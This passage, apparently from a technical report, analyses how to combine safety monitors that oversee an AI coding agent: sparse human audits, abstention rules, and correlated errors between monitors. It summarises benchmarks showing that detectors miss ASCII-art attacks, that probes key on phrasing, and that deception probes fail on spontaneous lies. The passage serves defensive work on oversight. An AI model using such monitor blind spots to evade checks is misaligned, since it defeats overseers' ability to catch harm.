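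Three methods turn an algorithm for full feedback into one that needs few labels. Each method divides the inputs into phases, picks random inputs to audit, and updates the weights only when a phase ends. Because the weights stay fixed within a phase, the expected regret on a randomly chosen input equals the average regret per input over the phase. The operator can therefore estimate the phase's total regret by multiplying the regret on an audited input by the number of inputs in the phase.

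In the simplest method, *separate learners*, the operator runs an independent algorithm for every combination of groups, such as "deletions by new users on production systems". For a combination with *n* inputs, the algorithm divides them into phases of *n*^(1/3) inputs and audits one input in each phase. This gives the best possible dependence on a group's size, but the number of combinations can double with every added group.

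*Fixed phases* use one sleeping-experts algorithm for all inputs. Each phase contains *T*^(1/3) inputs of any kind, and the operator audits one of them. The bound no longer grows exponentially with the number of groups, but it depends on the total number of inputs as well as the group's size, so it is weak for small groups.

*Adaptive phases* remove the dependence on the total. If group *g* has *T*(*g*) inputs overall, a phase ends as soon as any group has contributed *T*(*g*)^(1/4) inputs to it. For each group, the operator draws a random position up to that limit and audits the group's input at that position if the phase lasts long enough to reach it. Audits meant for one group can also fall on members of another, which adds a factor equal to the number of groups.

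The table gives the bounds for *G* groups, with *N* now counting every copy of a monitor. The numbers are for a group of 10,000 inputs out of 1,000,000. They leave out constants and a factor of √(ln *N*).

| Method | Bound on the group's regret, before multiplying by √(ln *N*) | With 3 groups | With 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learners | 2^(*G*/3) × *T*(*g*)^(2/3) | 928 | 4,680 |
| Fixed phases | *T*^(1/6) × *T*(*g*)^(1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
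| Adaptive phases | *G* × *T*(*g*)^(3/4) | 3,000 | 10,000 |

With fixed phases, a million inputs make 10,000 phases of 100 inputs, so the operator runs 10,000 audits. About 100 of those audits fall in the group. Regret on them is about √(100 ln *N*), or 10√(ln *N*). Each audit stands for 100 inputs, so multiplying by 100 gives 1,000√(ln *N*). With 20 monitors and three groups, there are 80 copies and the bound is about 2,100, or 0.21 per input in the group. With full feedback it would be 210, so auditing one input in 100 makes the bound ten times as high.

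Separate learners look slightly better for three groups, but they use more audits. If the three groups divide the inputs into eight combinations of equal size, each combination needs 2,500 audits, for a total of 20,000. Adaptive phases have a better bound than fixed ones for this group only when the total exceeds 729 million inputs. The coding agent would take 200 years to produce that many, though a large provider might take months. Fixed phases are therefore the most practical choice for an operator with more than a few groups, even though their bound is weak for small groups. Blum and Lykouris left open whether any efficient method could achieve *T*(*g*)^(2/3) without a separate learner for each combination.

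### Weighting audits by their probability

Fixed phases give every action the same chance of an audit, but an operator will usually want to audit suspicious actions more often. *Inverse-probability weighting* makes this possible without biasing the estimates. If an action has probability *q* of an audit and a monitor's loss on it is *ℓ*, the operator records a loss of *ℓ*/*q* if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The average recorded loss is then *q* × *ℓ*/*q* = *ℓ*, the true loss, for any *q* above zero. The operator has to set *q* before the audit and keep a record of it. Weighting cannot recover what the monitors missed on kinds of action that have no chance of an audit.

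The estimates can be right on average but still very noisy. In the coding-agent example, the general judge flags 116 actions a day, 16 of them harmful, and misses four harmful actions among the other 9,884. Suppose people audit 80 randomly chosen flags and 20 randomly chosen unflagged actions each day. They catch about 11 harmful actions a day, instead of the 14 they would catch by auditing 100 flags. The 20 audits of unflagged actions find a miss about once every four months, and each one counts as 494 misses in the estimate.

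Over a year, the judge misses 1,460 harmful actions, and the operator can expect to find about three of them. Finding two would give an estimate of about 1,000 misses, while finding five would give about 2,500, and neither result would be surprising. The typical relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of misses found. Reducing the error to 20% requires finding 25 misses, which would take more than eight years.

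Large weights on audited cases can also make the updates unstable, because one audited miss can count against a monitor as if it were hundreds. EXP4.AT limits this by setting its learning rate equal to the lowest probability with which it flags an action. The largest possible recorded loss is then 1 divided by the learning rate, so a single audit can shrink a monitor's weight by at most a factor of about 2.7 before rescaling. The drawback is that the monitors' weights change slowly.

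It would be better to concentrate the random audits where they are most likely to change the weights. Suppose 50 of the unflagged actions each day get a probability of harm above 50% from at least one monitor, and these include two of the four misses. Auditing ten of those 50 at random each day would find a miss every two or three days, and each miss found would count as only five misses. The other ten audits could cover the remaining unflagged actions, where finding a miss would still take more than a year.

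Far fewer labels can be enough when the choice between monitors is easy. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes an algorithm that decides in each round whether to request a label. If one expert is strictly better than the others on average, the algorithm needs roughly √*T* labels over *T* rounds, or on the order of 1,000 for a million rounds. In harder cases, it requests enough labels to keep the best possible worst-case regret.

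With random audits, SBayes has a better regret bound under log loss than the *T*^(2/3) rate, which applies to decisions that are simply right or wrong. If the operator audits a random 1% of all actions and updates the weights only on those, the regret on audited actions averages one-hundredth of the total. The total therefore averages at most 100 × ln *N*, or about 300 for 20 monitors, however long the deployment lasts.

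Those 300 units can still include many missed attacks. In the earlier example of an attack that only one of 20 monitors recognised, full feedback corrected the weights after a single miss. With random audits of 1% of cases, on average about 100 such attacks would occur before an audit revealed one.

### Choosing verifiers with a costly oracle

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents OMVV, a system that decides whether to accept a language model's answer to a question. OMVV combines learned weights, verifiers and random audits. The audits use an "oracle", which can reveal whether the answer is correct but costs more than any of the verifiers.

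For each answer, OMVV runs one verifier, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. A logistic regression combines the verifier's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with this one. OMVV accepts the answer if the result is above an upper threshold, rejects it if it is below a lower one, and queries the oracle in between. It also queries the oracle on a random fraction of the answers it accepts or rejects. These queries don't change the decision, but they can reveal that a threshold is too lenient.

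A verifier's loss is *λ* × (combined score − truth)² + (1 − *λ*) × cost, where the truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *λ* balances accuracy against cost. The squared error is known only if OMVV has drawn the verifier and queried the oracle, so OMVV divides the error by the probability of both events. If it draws a verifier half the time and checks 10% of accepted answers, the squared error from such a check is multiplied by 20. Each verifier's weight then shrinks exponentially with its estimated loss.

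The thresholds adjust in a similar way. Suppose the operator tolerates OMVV accepting 20% of wrong answers. When the oracle reveals a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step if OMVV had accepted it and falls by 0.2 of a step if not, with both changes divided by the probability of the query. The changes balance when OMVV accepts one wrong answer in five.

Hajihashemi and Shen tested OMVV with two small language models as verifiers, which cost 10% and 20% as much as an oracle query. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each of 200 to 600 problems per task, and the stream switched between easy and hard problems. For comparison, they ran an existing method with each verifier alone, and the table gives the better of the two results in each column. The cost of an oracle query is set at 1.

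| Task | Problems solved, single verifier | Problems solved, OMVV | Wrong answers accepted, single verifier | Wrong answers accepted, OMVV | Cost per answer, single verifier | Cost per answer, OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 69.8% | 73.3% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 0.343 | 0.308 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 85.5% | 55.6% | 18.4% | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| Trivia | 80.5% | 83.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 0.293 | 0.278 |
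| Algebra | 93.8% | 96.7% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 0.272 | 0.263 |

OMVV also kept its rate of wrongly rejected answers below the 20% target on every task. It chose the cheaper verifier 55% of the time on easy competition problems and 19% of the time on hard ones, although it had no information about their difficulty.

But switching verifiers may explain little of the improvement. In another test on competition problems, difficulty alternated with every problem, too fast for the weights to follow. OMVV still solved 3.75 percentage points more problems than the better single verifier, compared with 2.5 points more when difficulty changed every 100 problems. A likelier cause is that OMVV also uses the agreement between the model's answers, which the single-verifier method apparently did not, though the paper does not test OMVV without it.

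An operator who already runs several monitors on each action has no reason to copy the random choice of verifier, because one audit is enough to score every awake monitor. The operator then divides each score only by the probability of the audit, which makes the estimates less noisy.

Rare harm is a bigger obstacle to using OMVV for monitoring. In its main tests, wrong answers were common, and it queried the oracle on 15% to 25% of answers. Its guarantee allows the rate of accepted wrong answers to exceed the target by an amount whose main term is √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / (*Nq*)), where *N* is the number of wrong answers the verifier handled, *q* is the lowest probability of an oracle query, and *δ* is the permitted chance of failure. For a monitor that handled all 7,300 of the coding agent's harmful actions in a year, with random checks on 1% of actions and *δ* = 0.05, this term is 35 percentage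 points. If an operator set a target miss rate of 5%, the guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate would be no lower than 40% after a full year.

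## Inputs on which no monitor speaks or the monitors disagree

Sleeping regret counts only the rounds on which a monitor was awake, so it does not bound losses on rounds when every monitor abstains. If the coding agent's operator runs only the three narrow monitors, all three abstain on 6,700 of the day's 10,000 actions, and five of those 6,700 are harmful. The operator still has to decide how to handle all 6,700.

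### Four fallbacks

The table compares four fallbacks, using the earlier prices of one cent for a call to the general judge and $5 for an audit. It assumes that the judge has its usual error rates on these actions and that people always recognise harm.

| Fallback | Harmful actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked or delayed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 5 | 0 | $0 |
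| Block everything | 0 | 6,695 | $0 |
| Ask a person about everything | 0 | 6,695 | $33,500 |
| Run the general judge and audit its flags | 1 | 67 | $422 |

Blocking is better than allowing only if letting a harmful action through is more than about 1,340 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Asking a person costs $6,700 per harmful action stopped and would take 67 times as many audits as people have time for. The judge costs about $106 per harmful action stopped.

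The operator can choose a different fallback for each kind of action. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, suggest a conservative default policy for content moderation and human review for medical diagnosis. A coding agent's operator might allow file reads but ask a person about deletions. The right response also depends on why a monitor gave no verdict. If it timed out, for example, the operator can run it again. Allowing the action by default is dangerous wherever the agent can prevent the monitors from giving a verdict.

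Running the general judge on every action also restores a formal guarantee that, with four monitors at equal starting weights, SBayes's total log loss over all actions exceeds the judge's by at most ln 4, or about 1.4. But where only the judge gives a forecast, the combined forecast is the same as the judge's, so the guarantee doesn't protect against attacks that the judge misses.

### A specialist that wakes when the others sleep

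The SBayes guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses which monitors are awake. The operator can therefore add a specialist that wakes exactly when all the others abstain. Its forecast could be the share of actions in those cases that audits have found harmful.

A single specialist of this kind would never gain or lose weight, because no other specialist would be awake on the same rounds. It is better to add several with different fixed forecasts, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and use the audit results to adjust their weights. With equal starting weights, their combined forecast is 0.37%. After 300 random audits that find no harm, their shares of the weight are 55%, 42% and 3%, and the forecast is 0.08%. If the next audit finds a harmful action, the forecast rises to 0.43%.

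The same method works when a general judge scores every input. A more expensive model can run only on inputs where all the narrow monitors abstain, which limits its cost and provides a second score to compare with the judge's where the judge's would otherwise be the only one.

### How much harm a clean audit can miss

If the operator audits 1,000 random silent cases and finds no harm, the zero-errors bound still allows a harm rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 harmful cases per million silent cases.

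In the example, 1,000 audits would take ten days of people's time. The true rate among silent actions is 0.075%, so there is a 47% chance that the audits would find no harmful actions. The upper bound would then be 20 harmful actions a day in the gap, four times the true number. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 audits without a harmful case, or 300 days.

False-alarm rates have the same problem. In a test by Alfano and colleagues, a monitor built on the language model GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. They calculate that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%.

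The size of a coverage gap is much easier to measure than the harm in it, because the operator can count the inputs that get no verdict without auditing them. If a new version of the agent starts using a tool that no monitor covers, the operator can see coverage fall the same day. The operator can also plant known harmful actions of each type and check which ones get no verdict. This shows where the gaps are, but not how often real harm occurs in them.

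### Detectors that speak outside their competence

Counting abstentions misses gaps in coverage where a monitor gives a verdict it is not competent to give. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found large gaps of this kind in specialised safeguards. Its benchmark, BELLS, includes about 30 plainly worded harmful questions in each of 11 categories. LLM Guard caught at most 3% of the questions in any category, and Prompt Guard at most 20%. Neither caught any of the questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GPT-4, given a short prompt asking whether a question was harmful, caught all of those.

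Both products do recognise some known jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They are jailbreak specialists that return "harmless" on inputs where they should abstain. On plain questions, that verdict is no more informative than an abstention, and an operator who gave it the weight measured on jailbreaks would wrongly lower the combined signal.

The general models also missed harmful requests. GPT-4 caught 30% of harmful requests for expert advice, while Llama Guard 4, a specialised safeguard, caught 47%.

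Specialised safeguards did much better in the benchmark's successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The table lists leading systems of each type, with the share of harmful inputs each caught, followed by the share of harmless inputs it flagged. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, such as a web page.

| Task | Specialised system | General model |
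|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard: 94.9%, 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5%, 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3%, 81.9% | GPT-5.4: 86.4%, 12.5% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard: 92.1%, 0.3% | none caught more than 69.2% |

On plain harmful requests, the specialised system was also nearly four times as fast. On jailbreaks, the specialised detectors reacted to the disguise more than to the request inside it, so they often flagged harmless requests in the same disguise. The comparison on prompt injections is somewhat unfair to the general models, because they were asked about harm rather than injection.

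Adding monitors would not have closed every gap. When an attacker drew the harmful words as ASCII art, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks, and the other two also flagged most harmless ASCII art. Every system gave a verdict, so coverage was 100%, but an operator could not have built a reliable signal from those verdicts. Newer or larger general models did not solve this problem either. Within a model family, they mostly raised fewer false alarms rather than catching more attacks.

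### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes can fail even more sharply outside their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, each time with one set of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a harmful set they had not seen.

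To test what the probes had learned, the team replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When the team rephrased these prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

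Each of these probes was trained on a single small collection of harmful prompts, so their results are weak evidence about probes trained on broader data. The detection rate fell much less for Alfano's probe, which was trained on over a million labelled passages. At the setting that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in its own test set, it caught 78.7% of isolated harmful requests from an outside benchmark and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. A probe trained on good data can still miss attacks in a long prompt if its scores are averaged over the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that the linear probe that missed 99% of attacks in long prompts missed only 14% in short ones.

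Adding a short instruction to the input takes little compute and can recover part of the performance that probes lose on datasets left out of their training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) placed the instruction after the user's message, asked the model to classify the input, and ran the probe at the end of the instruction. This raised AUC on left-out datasets by up to about 4 points. AUC is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as "malicious" and "benign". The gain is smaller than the drop of 8 to 16 points on left-out datasets that Fomin found in earlier work.

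A good average can also hide large differences between kinds of case. Probes for deception are the clearest example:

- *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two models. The detectors separated lies that the researchers had prompted from truthful answers almost perfectly, but hardly distinguished spontaneous ones.
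- *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe with near-perfect results on familiar data can do worse than chance elsewhere.
- *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes separate probes for 16 types of deception. Specialising helped: on their own type, 12 of the 16 beat a baseline probe and eight ranked among the three best, compared with the three expected by chance. The other eight still fell outside the top three.

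An operator should therefore set each monitor's scope from test results on each kind of input, not just from the monitor's name or the purpose of its training data.

### Abstaining at a fixed price

Monitors that do not abstain may disagree. Suppose two monitors have equal weight under SBayes. The combined forecast is 50% if both give an action a 50% chance of harm, and also if one gives 99% and the other 1%. If both gave 50%, an audit leaves their weights unchanged. If they gave 99% and 1%, an audit leaves the monitor that was right with 99% of their combined weight. Scarce audits are therefore more useful on cases where the monitors disagree, and it can make sense for the combined signal to abstain on those cases.

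In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) study a learner that incurs a loss of 1 for a mistake and a loss *c* below ½ for abstaining. Every expert labels the input "harmful" or "harmless" in every round, and the learner reduces an expert's weight by a fixed factor each time that expert is wrong. If the majority label has a share *p*\* of the weight, the learner abstains with probability 2(1 − *p*\*) and otherwise outputs that label. It abstains 60% of the time when the weight is split 70–30, and always when it is split 50–50.

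With *N* experts, the expected regret against the best one is at most ln *N* / (2(1 − 2*c*)), however many rounds there are. For 20 experts, this bound is 3 if *c* = 0.25 and 75 if *c* = 0.49. Without abstention, the bound for 20 experts over a million rounds is about 1,220.

To see why the price matters, let *r* be the share of the weight on the wrong verdict. A learner that picked an expert at random, in proportion to weight, would have an expected loss of *r*. If *r* is below ½, the abstaining learner loses only by abstaining, so its expected loss is 2*rc*. If *r* is above ½, it also makes mistakes. In both cases, its expected loss is:

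*r* − (1 − 2*c*) × min(*r*, 1 − *r*)

The reduction in loss is largest when the experts are evenly split, which is also when choosing between them adds the most loss. With a small enough learning rate, these reductions offset all of the added loss except a fixed initial amount. The choice must be random, because an adversary can force any predictable rule to have a regret of at least *cT*/2 over *T* rounds.

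The penalty for abstaining may also vary, for example when auditors run out of time during the day. Extra regret then accumulates only on rounds where the penalty is close to ½.

This result only partly fits an operator's problem, because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally and assumes that the learner receives the outcome of every case, not just the audited ones.

### Abstaining for free on an attacker's inputs

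A fixed penalty for each abstention also penalizes the operator for correct caution during an attack. If an attacker sends half of all inputs, a signal that correctly abstains on them incurs the penalty every time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty, 2023) instead counts mistakes on every input but abstentions only on clean ones. Clean inputs are random draws from one fixed source. An adversary can inject any number of other inputs, and the learner never finds out which ones were injected. The true label always follows one fixed rule from a known class, so the adversary can choose strange inputs but cannot falsify their labels.

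Suppose an action is harmful whenever some score exceeds an unknown threshold. If the learner abstains on scores between the highest known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful, it never makes a mistake. Injected inputs can only narrow this interval. The *n*th clean input falls inside it with probability at most 2/*n*, so the learner abstains on fewer than 30 of the first million clean inputs on average.

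With other classes of rules, the learner has to risk mistakes to avoid abstaining often. In the earlier example with exactly one harmful pattern of action, a learner that allows everything makes a single mistake, while a learner that abstains whenever it is uncertain will abstain on every new pattern until the harmful one appears.

The limits depend on the class's *VC dimension* *d*, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. A threshold on one score has a VC dimension of 1. When the learner knows the clean source, Goel and colleagues' method makes on the order of *d*² log *T* mistakes over *T* inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues reduced the order to *d* log *T* in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026).

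Their method tracks the rules it has not yet eliminated and measures how much they could disagree about clean inputs. This measure starts no higher than (1 + *β*)*ᵈ*, where *β* is a setting, and never falls below 1. For each input, the method calculates the value the measure would take under each possible label. It abstains if both values exceed three-quarters of the current one, and otherwise picks the label with the higher value. If that label is wrong, the measure falls to the lower value, so each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The method therefore makes at most *d* ln(1 + *β*) / ln(4/3) mistakes, and the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2*T*/*β*. With *d* = 10 and *β* = *T* = 1,000,000, these limits are 480 mistakes and an expected two abstentions on clean inputs.

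A learner that does not know the clean source has to trade many more mistakes against abstentions. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The parameter *α* sets the balance between the two, and the last column gives the size of each kind of error when they are equal.

| Result | Mistakes | Clean abstentions | Each, for *d* = 1 and a million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Blanchard, February 2026 | *T*^(3*α*) | *d*²*T*^(1−*α*) | 31,600 |
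| Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026 | *T*^*α* | *dT*^(1−*α*) | 1,000 |

No method can improve on the November rates for every class. To prove this, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues build a stream from many blocks that look alike, only one of which is clean. Each block introduces new inputs on which any verdict is risky. With 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs, a learner that always gives a verdict makes on the order of one mistake per block, or 1,000 in total. A learner that always abstains has 1,000 abstentions counted against it, one for each input in the clean block. With 100 blocks of 10,000 inputs, the totals are about 100 mistakes for the first learner and 10,000 clean abstentions for the second.

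These rates help little in practice when harm is rare. With the proved constants, the November limit in the table's example is about 6,900 mistakes, while allowing everything would cause only 2,000 at the coding agent's base rate. An operator with a large record of trusted traffic is closer to the case of a known source, where the limits are far better. However, computing the measure takes time that typically grows exponentially with *d*.

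The tight result also assumes that the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. Similar rates for an attacker who reacts to the learner exist only for some classes. The limits for linear classifiers with *p* inputs include a factor of *p*⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for a probe that reads 1,000 numbers.

### Combining monitors that abstain into a signal that abstains

To handle attackers who react, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues combine a large family of experts, each of which may abstain. The combining rule, their Algorithm 5, needs no assumption about where inputs come from. All the experts start with equal weight, and each round has three steps:

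1. The signal abstains if the experts saying "harmful" and those saying "harmless" each hold less than a share *κ* of the total weight. Otherwise, it gives the verdict with more weight behind it.
2. If the signal abstained, it multiplies the weight of every expert that spoke by 1 + *γ*, whether or not that expert was right.
3. If the signal gave a verdict, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

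The table applies the rule with *κ* = 10%.

| Weight on "harmful" | Weight on "harmless" | Silent weight | Combined signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 91% | abstains |
| 12% | 3% | 85% | "harmful" |
| 45% | 40% | 15% | "harmful" |

In the last row, Neu and Zhivotovskiy's rule would usually abstain, since the experts are almost evenly divided. Algorithm 5 abstains only when too few trusted experts speak. An operator who also wants people to see contested cases needs a separate rule for them.

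Suppose one of *L* experts makes at most *M* mistakes in *T* rounds. Let *R* = 1 + ln *L* + *M* ln 2 and *γ* = *R*/(2*κT*). If *R* is at most 2*κT*, the signal makes at most 4*R*/*κ* mistakes and abstains on at most 8*κT* more rounds than that expert.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at 1. When the signal makes a mistake, experts with at least a share *κ* of the weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least *κ*/2 of the total. When the signal abstains, experts that spoke held less than 2*κ* of the weight, so the rewards multiply the total by at most 1 + 2*γκ*. Over all *T* rounds, the rewards multiply the total by at most *e*^*R*. The good expert's final weight is at least (1/*L*) × 2^(−*M*), multiplied by 1 + *γ* for each round on which it spoke and the signal abstained. This weight cannot exceed the total, which limits both the number of mistakes the signal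 makes and the number of rounds on which it abstains while the good expert speaks.

With 20 monitors, a million actions and a monitor that makes five mistakes, *R* is about 7.5. If *κ* is 1%, the signal makes at most 3,000 mistakes and abstains on at most 80,000 more actions than that monitor. Reducing *κ* to 0.1% lowers the limit on extra abstentions to 8,000 but raises the limit on mistakes to 30,000. The reward a monitor gets for speaking when the signal abstains is much smaller than the penalty for a mistake. At *κ* = 1%, it takes about 1,900 such rewards to make up for one mistake.

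*κ* has to be about 1.5% for the signal's limit on mistakes to fall below the 2,000 that come from allowing everything. That value permits roughly 120,000 extra abstentions, of which people could audit only 10,000.

The guarantee also requires a monitor that often gives a verdict and is almost never wrong. The secrets scanner abstains on 98% of actions, so a signal could match its abstentions and hardly ever give a verdict. The general judge always gives a verdict but makes 104 errors a day, or 10,400 in a million actions. If the judge is the comparison and *κ* is 10%, the limit on mistakes is about 290,000.

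An operator can still use the abstention rule without the reward for speaking, which would unfairly favour broad monitors over narrow ones. SBayes can set the weights, and the pipeline can use its fallback whenever the awake monitors hold too little of the total weight. No proof covers this combination, so the operator would have to choose the cutoff from past audits and keep it low enough that people have time to review the cases that fall below it.

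## Monitors that make the same mistakes

A fallback for silence or disagreement isn't triggered when every monitor gives the same wrong verdict. And when monitors that share mistakes flag the same action, the operator treats their agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

### What a second flag is worth

In the earlier example, a flag from the broader scanner had a likelihood ratio of 60 and one from the probe had a ratio of 20. If the two monitors err independently, the probability of harm after both flags is about 71%. If the probe only reacts to the same strings as the scanner, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 10.7%, as it was after the scanner's flag alone.

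Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and the operator can find the right figure by counting the actions that both monitors flag. In the example, 4.8 of these actions a day are harmful. The table shows what happens as the number of harmless actions flagged by both rises, while each monitor's own error rates stay the same.

| Harmless actions that both flag each day | Correlation between false alarms | Probability of harm when both flag |
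|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 32% |
| 40 | 0.27 | 10.7% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 8.8% |

A correlation of only 0.06 cuts the probability by more than half, because the eight extra joint false alarms a day outnumber the harmful actions. In the last row, the second flag is weak evidence *against* harm, because the probe flags half of the scanner's false alarms but only 40% of its correct detections.

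Shared misses do a different kind of damage. If two monitors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful actions, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept. The scanner misses 40% of harmful actions and the probe misses 60%. The share that both miss is 24% if their misses are independent and 31% if their misses have a correlation (*r*) of 0.3. If a flag from either monitor counts as a detection, that correlation lowers the pair's recall from 76% to 69%.

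The operator has to measure how strongly the monitors' errors are correlated on bad cases and on good cases separately. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors on bad cases than on good ones.

### Nine judges that count as two

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges whose average would be as noisy as the panel's. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

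*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance *s*² and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average of *n* errors has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, compared with *s*²/*n* for independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 therefore count as about two independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation never raises the count above 1/*r*, or about 2.3.

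*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation on RewardBench, where nine language models from seven families chose the better of two responses. The same judges also answered three sets of 1,000 questions about inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer for each question was the majority view of 100 people.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
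|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Inference (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it seemed. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect on the correlation between judges, and asking them to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

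Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but RewardBench has fixed answers and gave the lowest count. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel because Kohli identified that judge from the same answers. All nine judges were general language models that answered every question. A scanner, a probe and a code critic use different methods, so they may share fewer errors.

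### Accurate models with similar errors

Replacing old judges with better ones may make their errors overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on matching résumés to jobs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even after the team accounted for shared developers.

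Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so a fair comparison has to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent monitors that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases. If another pair with the same accuracy does so on 91% of cases, it has half of the possible agreement beyond chance, a similarity of 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues extended this measure to models' probabilities and to questions with several wrong answers in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

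One study found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. For all nine judges, scores correlated with similarity even after controlling for accuracy. An operator should therefore measure how a monitor's errors overlap with those of the agent it watches, as well as with those of other monitors.

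Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Under the formula, the three models count as 1.2 independent votes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives every model a large error in the same direction, and the correlation overstates how much the models share faulty reasoning.

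A test on newer models shows how shared mistakes hurt majority voting. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

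The majority vote beat the average model, which scored about 75%. A majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would have reached about 98%, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain. The 98.4% figure doesn't show that a better voting rule could have recovered the missing answers, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing independently would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

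*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that when every model is wrong, different wrong answers still reveal the failure. Monitors that answer only "harmful" or "harmless" lack this safeguard. Each input has only one possible wrong verdict, so when every monitor on a panel is wrong, they all give the same verdict.

### How often every monitor fails at once

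Each monitor's miss rate and the correlation between each pair don't determine how often all the monitors miss the same action. The table gives two invented sets of 100 harmful actions, each checked by three monitors. In both sets, each monitor misses 20 actions and any two monitors both miss 10, so every pairwise correlation is 0.375.

| Harmful actions missed by | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three monitors | 10 | 0 |
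| Exactly two | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 0 |
| None | 60 | 70 |

Blocking an action when any monitor flags it gives a recall of 90% in set A and 100% in set B. A majority vote gives 90% in set A and 70% in set B. The effective number of votes is 1.7 in both sets, so the operator can't use it to choose between the rules.

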